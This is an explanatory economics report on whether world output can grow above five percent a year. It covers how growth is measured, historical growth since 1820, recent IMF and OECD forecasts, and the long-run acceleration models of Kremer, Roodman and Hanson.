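# Can the World Economy Grow Faster Than Five Percent a Year? Long-Run Growth, Convergence and the Evidence on Acceleration

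## What five percent world growth means and how it is measured

World economic growth is the yearly increase in the quantity of goods and services that all countries together produce. Economists measure it with gross world product (GWP), the sum of every country's reported gross domestic product (GDP), adjusted for inflation. GDP is the value of all final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Statisticians count only final goods and services to avoid double counting, so they include the bread a household buys but don't add the flour used to make it.

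Gross world product (GWP) grew by about 3.5 percent in 2025. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects growth of 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Growth might rise above five percent and stay there if poor countries closed more of the income gap with rich ones, or if artificial intelligence sped up growth everywhere. Some economists who model the effect of artificial intelligence discuss rates far above five percent, and most of them reserve the word "explosive" for growth above 30 percent a year.

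### Real growth and the weight of each country

Real growth is the rise in quantities with prices held constant. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), which accompanied its April forecast, puts world output at $197.8 trillion in 2024 and $210.3 trillion in 2025. That is a rise of 6.3 percent, which is above five percent, but real growth in the same table is only 3.4 percent. Higher prices account for the rest.

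The size of world output also depends on how currencies are converted. The obvious method is to convert each country's output to dollars at market exchange rates, the rates at which banks trade currencies. But market rates mostly reflect things that cross borders, such as oil, machinery and financial assets. A haircut does not cross borders, and it costs far less in Dhaka than in Zurich because wages in Dhaka are lower. Market rates therefore make the output of poor countries look smaller than it is. Purchasing power parity (PPP) corrects for this by valuing the same goods and services at the same prices everywhere. The IMF puts world output in 2025 at $210.3 trillion at PPP and $118.2 trillion at market rates.

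Using PPP changes how much each country counts in the world average, but not the country's own growth rate. India's growth for 2025 in the IMF table is 7.6 percent under either method. That year the economies that the IMF classes as advanced grew by 1.9 percent, and the emerging and developing ones by 4.4 percent. World growth was 3.4 percent at PPP and 2.9 percent at market rates. These figures imply that the emerging group has a weight of about 60 percent at PPP (0.4 × 1.9 + 0.6 × 4.4 = 3.4) and about 40 percent at market rates (0.6 × 1.9 + 0.4 × 4.4 = 2.9). World growth is higher at PPP because PPP gives more weight to poorer countries, which grow faster.

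The gap between world growth at PPP and at market exchange rates varies over time. From 2008 to 2017, emerging economies grew by 5.0 percent a year and advanced ones by 1.3 percent, and world growth averaged 3.3 percent at PPP and 2.4 percent at market rates. In 2021, when both groups rebounded at similar speed, the two measures of world growth were close, at 6.7 and 6.5 percent.

Most of the gap between the World Bank's and the IMF's headline forecasts for 2026 comes from how they weight countries. In June, the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) forecast that world growth would slow from 2.9 percent in 2025 to 2.5 percent in 2026, compared with the IMF's forecast of 3.1 percent for 2026. The Bank's headline figures use market exchange rates. With PPP weights, which the IMF uses, the same report gives 3.5 percent for 2025 and 2.9 percent for 2026. The two institutions therefore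 differ by about 0.2 points on the outlook for 2026, and the remaining 0.4 points come from the weighting.

PPP is the better choice for measuring how much the world produces, and growth rates in the rest of this report are PPP rates unless the text states otherwise. However, PPP conversion factors rest on large international price surveys taken years apart, and statisticians have to estimate the factors for the years between. Five percent growth is also easier to reach at PPP than at market exchange rates.

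### Growth in total and growth per person

An economy can grow because it has more people or because each person produces more. The two parts multiply:

(1 + total growth) = (1 + population growth) × (1 + growth per person)

At low rates simple addition comes close enough.

The IMF table reports output per person for groups of countries, so population growth can be estimated by subtracting growth in output per person from growth in total output. In 2025 output per person grew by 3.4 percent in emerging and developing economies and by 1.6 percent in advanced ones. Total output grew by 4.4 and 1.9 percent respectively, which implies population growth of roughly 1.0 and 0.3 percent. Advanced economies have about a seventh of the world's people, so world population growth is about 0.9 percent a year.

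At the current pace of population growth, five percent total growth means about 4.1 percent per person, compared with about 2.6 percent in 2025, when total growth was 3.5 percent. Output per person doubles in 27 years at 2.6 percent and in 17 years at 4.1 percent. If population growth slowed further, per-person growth would have to rise towards five percent to keep total growth at five percent.

Total growth can be much faster than growth per person. As a group, low-income countries grew by 5.4 percent a year from 2008 to 2017, but their output per person grew by only 2.7 percent, so population growth accounted for about half of the increase. Emerging and developing economies as a whole grew more slowly in total over those years, at 5.0 percent, but faster per person, at 3.3 percent.

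### Compounding

Growth compounds, so small differences in the growth rate become large differences in output over time. If an economy grows at rate g, written as a decimal, its doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. A common shortcut is to divide 70 by the rate in percent. This works well at five percent, where it gives 14 years, but badly at 30 percent, where it gives 2.3 years instead of 2.6.

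| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 10 years | Size after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 23.4 years | 1.34 times | 4.4 times |
| 3.1 percent | 22.7 years | 1.36 times | 4.6 times |
| 3.5 percent | 20.1 years | 1.41 times | 5.6 times |
| 5 percent | 14.2 years | 1.63 times | 11.5 times |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | 13.8 times | about 498,000 times |

Over a 50-year working life, five percent growth would leave the world economy more than two and a half times as large as three percent growth would. Even if the 30 percent growth in the last row could not last 50 years, a decade of it would produce an economy with no precedent.

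### The ten-year test

In this report, "sustained five percent growth" means that real growth in PPP-weighted gross world product averages at least five percent over ten years, since one good year proves little. This is a working test, not an official standard. Ten years at five percent would multiply output by 1.63, raising it from $210 trillion in 2025 to about $343 trillion in 2035, at 2025 prices. At 3.1 percent, it would reach about $285 trillion.

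This report averages growth over ten years because a single year can mislead. World output grew by 6.7 percent in 2021, on the IMF's April figures, but it had fallen by 2.7 percent the year before, so growth averaged 1.9 percent across the two years. Much of the growth in 2021 came from idle capacity returning to use as shops, factories and airlines reopened after the pandemic, which can happen only once per slump. Even without a slump before it, a single year of 6.7 percent in a decade that otherwise grew at 3.3 percent a year would raise the ten-year average to only 3.6 percent.

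A decade that contained one year like 2020 could still average five percent growth, but the other nine years would have to average 5.9 percent. Wars and oil shocks also affect growth in single years. The IMF's *Global Economy Tested Again* (2026) forecast growth of 3.1 percent for 2026, and would have forecast 3.4 percent if war had not broken out in the Middle East. Quarterly figures are even noisier. The IMF put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at an annualized 3.9 percent.

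Recent world growth has been well below this standard. It averaged 3.3 percent a year from 2008 to 2017. The average for 2018 to 2027, based on the April figures, is 3.1 percent, with forecasts used for the last two years.

### Two routes to five percent

Economists say that countries already using the best available methods are at the technological frontier. They measure the frontier by output per person in those countries, usually with the United States as a stand-in. A country at the frontier can raise output per person by investing more or by getting more people into work, but in the long run it needs new and better methods. A country far behind can grow by adopting existing methods, such as electric power, container ports, hybrid seed and modern accounting. World growth can therefore speed up if the frontier moves faster or if the countries behind it catch up faster.

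Catch-up, or convergence, is the narrowing of income gaps as poorer countries grow faster per person than richer ones. The strong form, unconditional convergence, means that poorer countries grow faster on average, with nothing else held constant. The weak form, conditional convergence, means that they grow faster than richer countries with similar saving, schooling, institutions and population growth. Conditional convergence could hold without unconditional convergence if poor countries mostly lack the saving or institutions that growth needs, and the poorest would then not catch up.

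The convergence rate is the share of the logarithmic income gap that a country closes each year. Because the gap is logarithmic, a country that moves from a quarter of frontier income to half has closed half of it. A country that starts at a quarter of frontier income and converges at two percent a year at first grows about 2.8 points faster than the frontier. After 35 years it has reached half of frontier income, and its advantage has shrunk to 1.4 points. Catch-up growth therefore slows as a country approaches the frontier. Growth at the frontier has no such built-in limit, but it depends on new ideas that nobody can simply copy from abroad.

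Convergence alone does not guarantee fast world growth. From 2008 to 2017, output per person grew 2.5 percentage points a year faster in emerging economies than in advanced ones. In 2025 it grew 1.8 points faster. World growth was still about the same, at 3.3 percent a year in the earlier period and 3.4 percent in 2025, because much of the earlier convergence came from slow growth in advanced economies, where output per person rose by 0.8 percent a year.

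With the weights derived above, if advanced economies kept growing at 1.9 percent, emerging economies would have to grow by about 7.1 percent, up from 4.4, for the world to reach five. If emerging economies stayed at 4.4 percent, advanced economies would have to grow by about 5.9 percent. At market exchange rates, the world would grow by only 4.0 percent in the first case and 5.3 percent in the second, so only the second would count as five percent growth by that measure. Neither case is realistic as it stands. Faster progress in advanced economies would give poorer countries more to copy, and growth would probably rise in both groups.

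### What GDP leaves out

GDP counts what people produce for sale, valued at the prices buyers pay, plus a few items, such as government services, that statisticians value at cost. It does not measure well-being. Three things it misses could matter for a claim about acceleration.

Free goods are the most familiar example of value that GDP misses. GDP counts a free search engine or chatbot mainly through the advertising it sells or the subscriptions other customers pay for, and leaves out its value to the people who use it free. If a free online encyclopaedia drives a printed one out of business, measured output falls, even though readers have more to read. GDP also largely misses the gain from new products. Statisticians can compare this year's price of a mobile phone with last year's, but in the year phones first arrive there is no earlier price to compare.

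Quality is the hardest of the three. If a computer costs the same as last year's and runs twice as fast, statisticians have to decide how much of the improvement to count as extra output. When they count too little, they overstate inflation and understate real growth. A commission of economists under Michael Boskin reported to the US Senate in 1996 that American consumer price statistics overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year. That is a large error, but a constant error doesn't hide an acceleration, because it lowers measured growth by the same amount before and after. Measured growth can miss an acceleration, or show one that didn't happen, only if the size of the error changes.

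Artificial intelligence could well produce such a change, in either direction. Suppose that AI services make up one percent of all spending, that spending on them stays flat, and that the price of a given quality of service halves within a year. If statisticians record the whole fall in price, real growth that year is about three quarters of a point higher. If they treat the service and its price as unchanged, the improvement adds nothing. Their choice would therefore change measured growth by half the gap between 3.5 and five percent.

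Measured growth can also exceed real improvement. National accounts leave out unpaid housework, so when a parent takes a job and hires a carer, GDP rises by both wages, even though the child was already being looked after. Multinational companies can change a country's figures by shifting patents and profits across borders. Ireland, where many of them book their earnings, grew by 12.3 percent in 2025 in the IMF's table, and the IMF quoted a growth rate for the euro area without Ireland. These shifts largely cancel out in the world total. Some national figures are poor. The World Bank publishes no growth data for Venezuela because it lacks reliable numbers, while the IMF gives an estimate.

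Suppose true growth were five percent a year for a decade but the statistics showed 3.5 percent. By the end of the decade, the accounts would be missing about $46 trillion of output a year at 2025 prices, more than a fifth of world output in 2025. Unrecorded output from free services and quality improvements would have to grow by that much, on top of whatever statisticians miss today, for five percent growth to be recorded as the present rate.

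## World growth since 1820 in the national accounts

Governments have published national accounts for most of the world only since about 1950. Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, counted ten countries that had official estimates of national income before the Second World War. Angus Maddison, a British economist, spent decades estimating output for earlier years. He compared countries' output in 1990 at PPP and worked backwards using growth rates that historians had reconstructed for each country from censuses, tax records, trade statistics, wages and prices. The Maddison Project, a group of economic historians, has been revising his figures since 2010.

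The early figures are rough. In a chapter for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Bolt and van Zanden, who work on the Project's updates, grade the data by region and year from 1 (official statistics) to 4 (proxies). For 1870 they give Western Europe a 2 and every other region a 3 or a 4. From 1950 they give every region a 1, although they still call the figures for sub-Saharan Africa comparatively weak.

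The table below gives average growth in percent a year. Growth per person for 1870 to 2010 comes from *Introduction to Volume II* (Broadberry and Fukao, 2021), which uses the Project's 2013 edition. The figures for 1820–70 and for the years after 2010 are calculated from the income levels in Bolt and van Zanden's chapter. Population growth is calculated from standard estimates of world population (1.04 billion in 1820, 1.27 billion in 1870, 1.79 billion in 1913, 2.53 billion in 1950, 3.92 billion in 1973 and 7.5 billion in 2016). Total growth combines population growth with growth per person.

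| Period | Total output | Output per person | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 1973–2016 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

These rates agree well with the Project's newest edition, from 2023. The University of Groningen, where the Project is based, reports that world output per person rose by 1,271 percent between 1820 and 2020, to 13.7 times its starting level. Extending the rates in the table to 2020 gives about 13.3 times.

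World growth today is close to its average since 1900. According to HumanProgress, a statistics website of the Cato Institute, the world economy grew from $3.4 trillion in 1900 to more than $121 trillion in 2018, at 2011 prices, or slightly more than 3 percent a year. Output per person grew by about 2.6 percent in 2025, up from an average of about 1.7 percent a year between 1900 and 2016, but slower population growth has offset the difference.

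### The boom of 1950 to 1973

World output grew by 4.9 percent a year from 1950 to 1973, a period economic historians call the Golden Age, and it grew faster in the second half of the period than in the first. On Bolt and van Zanden's figures, output per person rose by 2.7 percent a year in the 1950s and by 3.1 percent a year in the 1960s. World population grew by about 2 percent a year in the 1960s, so total output grew by about 5.2 percent a year in that decade.

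The 1960s are therefore the only calendar decade since 1820 to pass the ten-year test. The margin is so small that an error of a quarter of a percentage point would reverse the result, and the Soviet Union and China, whose statistics were poor, made up a sizeable part of the world economy. Economic historians have already revised China's official growth rates since 1952 downwards.

Population growth accounted for about two fifths of growth during the boom. Because population now grows more slowly, total growth would be only about 4 percent even if output per person rose at its 1960s pace. Reaching 5 percent would now require output per person to grow 4.1 percent a year, a third faster than in the best decade on record.

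Part of the growth per person was recovery from two world wars and a depression. Broadberry and Fukao put German output per person in 1950 at $3,881 in 1990 prices. Both Germany and Japan produced less per person that year than in 1929. Factories and railways were in ruins, but most of the engineers and skilled workers who knew how to run them were still there, and rebuilding with known methods is faster than developing new ones.

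Recovery from the wars could explain roughly 0.7 points of the 2.9 percent annual growth in world output per person from 1950 to 1973. Output per person grew by 1.3 percent a year from 1870 to 1913. If it had stayed on that path, it would have been about 18 percent higher in 1950 than it was, and regaining that ground by 1973 would have required the extra 0.7 points a year. The old trend and the recovery together account for 2.0 points, which leaves about 0.9 unexplained. This assumes that the world would have kept growing at its pre-1914 rate without the wars, which nobody can know.

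Catch-up accounts for much of the rest. Output per person in Western Europe grew by 4.0 percent a year, rising from 47 percent of the American level in 1950 to 68 percent in 1973. Japan's rose from 20 percent to 69 percent, growing by around 8 percent a year in the 1950s and 1960s. European and Japanese firms could adopt mass production, electrical machinery and chemical processes that American firms had been using for decades. Millions of workers also left farms for factories and offices, where they produced more.

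The boom did not depend on the poorest countries. Output per person in China and India stayed at around 5 percent of the American level for most of the period, and in Africa it grew by 1.9 percent a year, more slowly than in the United States. Asia as a whole grew by 3.7 percent a year, but much of that growth came from Japan. The United States and the other British offshoots (Australia, Canada and New Zealand) grew by 2.4 percent, their fastest rate in any of the four periods that Broadberry and Fukao compare. World growth therefore rose by both routes at once, as the frontier grew faster and Europe and Japan closed in on it.

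Trade helped output grow. The volume of world trade in goods grew by nearly 8 percent a year, well ahead of output. Governments cut tariffs in successive rounds of negotiation under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, and six Western European countries formed a common market in 1957. Larger markets let firms build bigger plants, and imports brought new machinery to countries that could not make it. It is hard to say how much trade contributed, though, because countries that grow quickly for other reasons also trade more.

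Young populations raised total growth more than growth per person. Death rates fell quickly in poor countries after 1945 while birth rates stayed high, and many rich countries had a baby boom. Children add to the population at birth but to output only some 15 or 20 years later, so for much of the period the extra people held down output per person.

### Why the boom ended

The end of the boom is usually dated to the oil shock of the winter of 1973–74, when the price of crude oil roughly quadrupled shortly after the postwar system of fixed exchange rates had collapsed. Inflation rose, and governments and central banks eventually held back spending to bring it down. These events explain when growth slowed, but not why it stayed low. Oil was cheap again by 1986, yet world output per person grew by only 1.3 percent a year in the 1980s and 1.9 percent in the 1990s.

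A better explanation is that the boom used up its own sources of growth. The countries that had fought in the war had rebuilt by the end of the 1950s. Western Europe's catch-up then tailed off at around 70 percent of American output per person. Japan's growth per person fell from about 8 percent a year to 3 percent in the 1970s and 1980s and to less than 1 percent after 1990. As a region nears the technological frontier, it has less to copy, and most of the workers who wanted to leave farming have already left.

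Growth per person also slowed in the United States, the frontier economy, from 2.5 percent a year between 1950 and 1973 to 1.6 percent between 1973 and 2010. After fifty years, economists still disagree about the cause. The Soviet bloc stagnated and then collapsed, and by 1998 output per person in the former Soviet Union had fallen to 14.5 percent of the American level. A debt crisis halted growth per person in Latin America in the 1980s. Asia was the exception, with growth per person of 3.8 percent a year from 1973 to 2010, slightly faster than during the postwar boom.

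Slower population growth accounts for about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.6-point fall in total growth between 1950–73 and 1973–2016. The rest came from slower growth in output per person.

### Years above five percent since 1980

In the IMF's annual series, which starts in 1980, world growth at PPP has exceeded five percent only in 2004, 2006, 2007, 2010 and 2021. It was close to five and a half percent in each of the first four of those years, and about 4.9 percent in 2005. At market exchange rates, growth exceeded five percent only in 2021.

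The highest ten-year average growth rate in the series is about 4.2 percent, for the decade to 2008. No ten-year window contains more than four years of growth above five percent, and every window with four includes 2009, when world output shrank slightly in the financial crisis. Growth in 2010 and 2021 was in each case a rebound from a slump.

The years 2004 to 2007 are the most informative about whether five percent growth is possible, because they did not follow a world recession. World output grew by about 5.3 percent a year and population by about 1.25 percent, so output per person grew by about 4 percent a year. That was faster than in the 1960s and close to what five percent total growth would require today, but it lasted only four years.

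The surge came from poorer countries. Between 2000 and 2010, on Bolt and van Zanden's figures, output per person grew by 1.4 percent a year in Western Europe and 0.8 percent in the United States and the other offshoots, with both rates pulled down by the crisis at the end of the decade. Output per person roughly doubled in China and grew by about 5 percent a year in India. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, which gave its exporters secure access to foreign markets, and it invested a very large share of its income in factories, housing and roads.

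China's demand for oil, metals and food then raised the prices that other developing countries received for their exports. Africa's GDP per person, which had fallen to 5.3 percent of the American level at the end of the 1990s, recovered to 6.7 percent by 2010. The former Soviet Union's rose from 14.5 to 25.4 percent. Some of this growth was again recovery, since the Soviet collapse and the East Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 had left factories and workers idle. Easy credit in rich countries also supported demand until 2008.

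It is uncertain whether world growth per person in the 2000s matched the postwar boom. In the Maddison data, it was 2.9 percent a year in 2000–2010, the same as in 1950–73. The 2000–2010 figure is probably a little high. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* explains that the Maddison Project adjusts each country's growth between 1990 and 2011 by a constant amount so that its series matches the price surveys of both years. The IMF series implies growth of about 2.6 percent a year for 2000–2010.

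The surge faded because credit dried up in 2008, commodity prices fell sharply after 2014, and China slowed as it grew richer. China's economy grew by about 14 percent in 2007, while the OECD forecasts 4.6 percent for 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OECD hikes global growth outlook despite energy shock* (2026). India, forecast to grow by 7.5 percent, is now the fastest-growing large economy, but it is much smaller than China.

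### Two percent a year in the United States

Growth at the frontier has been much steadier. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones (2026) says American output per person has grown steadily at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years.

Two percent is a rounded figure. The American levels that Broadberry and Fukao report give average growth of 1.8 percent a year from 1870 to 2010. Growth was 1.8 percent from 1870 to 1913, 1.6 percent from 1913 to 1950, 2.5 percent from 1950 to 1973 and 1.6 percent from 1973 to 2010. Bolt and van Zanden's chapter implies a slightly lower average of 1.7 percent for 1870–2016, partly because they raised the estimate of American income in the early twentieth century to fit a new comparison with Britain. American growth still varied less between periods than growth elsewhere. In Western Europe, it went from 0.7 percent in one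 period to 4.0 percent in the next.

The great inventions have had surprisingly little visible effect on growth rates. The first commercial power station in New York opened in 1882, and by 1930 about two thirds of American homes had electricity. Yet growth from 1913 to 1950, a period that includes the Depression, was slightly slower than before 1913. Personal computers spread from the late 1970s, but growth from 1973 to 2010 was slower than in the previous 23 years. Productivity growth did rise for about a decade from the mid-1990s, when firms invested heavily in computers and the internet, but then it slowed again.

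Without electricity and computers, growth might well have fallen as older sources, such as railways and the settlement of new farmland, ran out. On this reading, the 2 percent trend is the sum of contributions from many technologies that each rise and fade, and a new one has to be very large just to keep the total where it was. New technologies also take decades to spread, because firms have to rebuild factories and retrain staff around them, so they add a little to growth over many years instead of causing a jump. GDP also leaves out part of the gain.

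A technology can change nearly every industry and leave the growth rate about where it was. If artificial intelligence resembles electricity in this way, the best guess for growth at the frontier is still about 2 percent per person a year. If every country grew at that pace, world output would grow about 2.9 percent a year with today's population growth, and catch-up by poorer countries would have to supply the other 2.1 points needed to reach 5 percent.

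But 150 years of one country's history is limited evidence, because it includes only a handful of technologies on the scale of electricity, and all of them left people doing most of the work. Jones considers machines that could perform every task a human can, and he thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence would make growth accelerate, though slowly at first. The American record cannot rule that out, since no such machine existed during that period.

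### The current outlook

Official forecasters expect no acceleration in the next few years. In October the IMF forecast world growth of 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027, both below the 3.5 percent average of the previous two years (Business Standard, 2026). It called medium-term prospects "lackluster" and found that growth had become more concentrated, with 32 economies accounting for 95 percent of it, down from 54 six months earlier.

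The newest official figures are slightly higher. On 4 December 2026 the OECD forecast growth of 3.2 percent for 2026 and 3.3 percent for both 2027 and 2028, according to The Business Times' *OECD lifts global growth forecasts as economy weathers energy shock* (2026). In September it had forecast 2.9 percent for 2026 and 3.0 percent for 2027. It attributed the upgrade to strong third-quarter growth in several large economies, government support, and a boom in investment and trade related to artificial intelligence. It warned that a fall in share prices, combined with costly energy and higher financial risk premiums, could reduce growth in 2027 by 0.7 percentage points.

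Forecasts like these are often wrong, but usually by tenths of a percentage point when there is no crisis. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) forecast growth of 3.2 percent for 2025 with less than three months of the year left, and the outcome was about 3.5 percent. Since then, the Fund's forecast for 2026 has stayed between 3.0 and 3.3 percent through a war in the Middle East and a boom in technology investment.

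If the OECD's growth forecasts for 2026 to 2028 are right, the world economy would have to grow by about 6.1 percent a year from 2029 to 2034 to average five percent over the decade from 2025 to 2034.

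## Ten thousand years of output estimates and the case for acceleration

World output has grown far faster since 1820 than it did before. If growth tends to rise as the economy gets bigger, the slowdown since 1973 may be a pause, and growth above five percent would continue a very old pattern. The argument depends on estimates of output for centuries when nobody measured it.

### How economists estimate ancient output

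Economists estimate output before 1820 by multiplying two guesses, population and income per person. Income is easier to guess than it might seem, because for most of history almost everyone lived near subsistence. Maddison put subsistence at $400 a year in 1990 prices. For population, historians use censuses where they exist, as in ancient China and Rome, and elsewhere estimate how many people the local kind of farming could feed.

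David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compiled the series below in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). He took most population figures up to 1400 from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and later ones from Maddison. The growth rates in the last column follow from his output figures.

| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person (1990 dollars) | Output (billions) | Growth since previous row (percent a year) |
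|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 400 | 1.6 | |
| 1 CE | 168 | 467 | 78 | 0.04 |
| 1000 | 265 | 453 | 120 | 0.04 |
| 1500 | 438 | 625 | 274 | 0.17 |
| 1820 | 1,042 | 712 | 741 | 0.3 |
| 1913 | 1,793 | 1,543 | 2,767 | 1.4 |
| 1950 | 2,528 | 2,104 | 5,318 | 1.8 |
| 1973 | 3,923 | 4,081 | 16,009 | 4.9 |
| 2019 | 7,620 | 9,663 | 73,640 | 3.4 |

The data in the early rows are very weak. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plainer account of the same work, quotes McEvedy and Jones defending their figures: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Published population estimates rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but partly because researchers copied and adjusted one another's figures. The compilers of HYDE, a database of historical population and land use, put the possible error at 25 percent either way for 1700, 75 percent for 1 CE and 100 percent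 for 10,000 BCE.

Errors of that size are enough to reverse the early trend. In the table, population grew about 0.04 percent a year before 1 CE and 0.06 percent a year from then to 1500, which looks like acceleration. But HYDE's range for 1 CE includes 294 million people, 75 percent more than the table has. If that figure is right, growth slowed from 0.04 to 0.03 percent.

The income figures are no more certain. Maddison estimates that income per person fell slightly between 1 CE and 1000, from $467 to $453. The economist Brad De Long, who inferred early incomes from the speed of population growth, estimates that it rose from $404 to $494. Roodman filled the gaps between Maddison's dates by assuming that income moved with population. His series therefore shows world income per person falling after the Black Death, although incomes in Europe probably rose because fewer people shared the land.

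No plausible error in the early estimates would remove the acceleration around the Industrial Revolution. Doubling the population estimate for 10,000 BCE would change average growth over the next ten thousand years by less than 0.01 percentage points, while growth after 1820 was more than one percentage point higher than in any earlier period. It is still unclear whether growth was already rising before about 1500.

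### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer explained rising growth with a loop between people and ideas, building on work by the demographer Ronald Lee. A simple version starts with farming on a fixed amount of land:

Y = A × P^α

Y is output, P is population and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is below one because each extra worker on the same land adds less output than the last.

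Thomas Malthus argued that when income per person rises above subsistence, more children survive and population grows until income falls back to that level. In the long run Y/P therefore equals a fixed subsistence income, and better technology leads to a larger population at the same standard of living. If α is two thirds, a one percent improvement in technology eventually supports three percent more people.

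The last step concerns where technology comes from. Kremer assumed that each person has the same small chance of having a useful idea. Ideas differ from land or tools in that one farmer's use of crop rotation leaves just as much of it for everyone else. A population twice as large therefore produces twice as many ideas, and every idea can benefit everybody, so technology improves twice as fast:

growth of A = q × P

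Since population follows technology, the population growth rate is also proportional to population size, P. More people produce more ideas, and those ideas make it possible to feed more people.

Growth still accelerates under the weaker assumption that earlier inventions do not help later ones, so that each person adds a fixed amount to technology rather than a fixed percentage. Population growth then rises in proportion to P^α, more slowly than in proportion to P. Kremer tested the idea on a population series going back a million years and estimated that growth rose roughly in proportion to population, with an exponent between about 1.0 and 1.2. His data had all the weaknesses described above.

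### The time left on a hyperbolic curve

Applied to output, the same pattern is:

dY/dt = aY^(1+B)

Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, g = aY^B. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant and output rises exponentially. If B is above zero, growth is hyperbolic, and each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B.

A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date. To find it, collect the Y terms on one side and integrate from today's output, Y₀, to infinity. If T is the number of years this takes:

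1 / (B × Y₀^B) = a × T

Today's growth rate, g₀, equals a × Y₀^B, so:

T = 1 / (B × g₀)

With Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for B and growth at 3 percent, T is 1 / (0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. T would be 33 years if B were 1, as in Kremer's simplest case, and 133 years if B were 0.25.

On the 61-year path to the singularity, economic growth would reach five percent after about 24 years and 30 percent after about 55. The first decade to average five percent would begin about 18 years in. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, a short analysis of De Long's data, finds that an economy growing by 1 percent a year would reach infinity after about 200 years, which corresponds to a B of 0.5.

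### Roodman's model of growth with chance

Real history does not follow a smooth curve, since plagues and wars push output off course and the effects last. Roodman therefore added random shocks to the equation, using mathematics that financial economists had developed to price options:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The term with s is the part of output that people reinvest in producing more. The term with δ, which is negative, covers decay, such as lost knowledge. The last term is random, where dW is a tiny random step and σ sets the size of the shocks. Because growth depends on output, a shock in one year changes growth in all later years.

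Roodman fitted the model to 35 observations from 10,000 BCE to 2019, using one per decade after 1950 and giving the oldest about a third of the weight of the newest. The paper is dated June 2020, and the version Roodman posted to a public archive in May 2026 still uses data ending in 2019.

His estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, half the simulated paths reach infinity by 2047, and the 95 percent range extends 16 years on either side of that year. The chance that a path never reaches infinity is about one in 10^69. Paths that start in 10,000 BCE vary far more. One takes off by 3000 BCE, and others have not taken off by 5000 CE. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, a close fit for an equation with only four parameters.

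The median date is fairly robust to errors in the early data. If Roodman shrinks or inflates the ancient figures by the full margins of error in HYDE, the median moves only to 2050 or 2043. Extending the data back to one million BCE, or using annual data after 1950, gives medians between 2041 and 2073.

But 2047 is only 28 years after 2019, whereas the formula above gives 61 years. The two differ because the fitted curve does not pass through today's growth rate. At 2019 output, the curve implies growth of about 7 percent, but actual growth that year was 2.9 percent. In 1965, during the postwar boom, actual growth was above the curve, at more than 5 percent compared with about 2.5 percent.

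Roodman found the same fault in his own checks. He refitted the model repeatedly, each time using only the data before a given date, and calculated the percentile at which the next observation fell among the simulated paths. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 fell above the 90th percentile, and the four most recent observations were all low. In the fit to the whole series, output falls to a lower percentile at each date after 1960. The model therefore fails to predict either the Industrial Revolution or the slowdown.

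The model has done badly when tested against the years since 2019. Its median path has world output rising by more than half between 2019 and 2025, but output rose by about a fifth. The pandemic explains only a small part of the shortfall.

Roodman reads the result as evidence that "the human project is intrinsically unstable", not as a forecast of infinite output, which physics rules out. Standard growth models produce steady growth only because some input, usually population or technology, grows at a fixed rate set outside the model. When Roodman let every input depend on output, growth either sped up or died away. In two simulations whose starting stocks of technology, capital and skills differed by about 0.3 percent, one economy took off around 1800 and the other sank into permanent poverty. In another, growth used up natural resources, and output surged and then collapsed to zero.

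This is a fair point about theory, but it fits the evidence less well. If steady growth almost never happens, America's 150 years of it must be a coincidence or a passing phase. Roodman allows for either, since earlier slowdowns also ended in bursts of innovation.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, reads the same history as a few long periods of constant growth separated by jumps to faster growth. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised several times up to 2000) fits De Long's output figures over two million years, with some changes to the prehistoric ones, and finds three modes. In the hunting mode, output doubled every 224,000 years. Farming, with a doubling time of 909 years, took over around 4900 BCE. The industrial mode has a doubling time of 6.3 years, but the transition from farming is so gradual that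 industry's contribution overtakes farming's only in 2020.

These exponential curves fitted much better than a hyperbola, with an average error of 1.7 percent, against 10 percent for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004. The comparison favours Hanson's curves, though, because they have more parameters to adjust. When fitted to data up to 1900, a simple sum of four exponential terms implied that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold growth in his data. The three-mode version, which Hanson preferred, implied 22-fold growth.

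Hanson then asked what a fourth mode would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. Each mode had been more than a hundred times faster than the one before, so the next would double output every one to three weeks. To estimate when it would begin, he assumed each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. One way of counting gave dates of 1976 and 1996, which have passed, and another gave 2067, 2075 and 2120. His last revision, Hanson (2000), says the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

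On a hyperbolic path, growth climbs through four and five percent over decades, so people would see the acceleration coming. In Hanson's illustration, they would have almost no warning. A new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4 percent of its old value in 2040 and by 6 percent of that value in 2041, roughly from 3.0 to 3.2 percent. Within six years the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Under Hanson's account, a long run of steady 3 percent growth is no evidence against a later jump.

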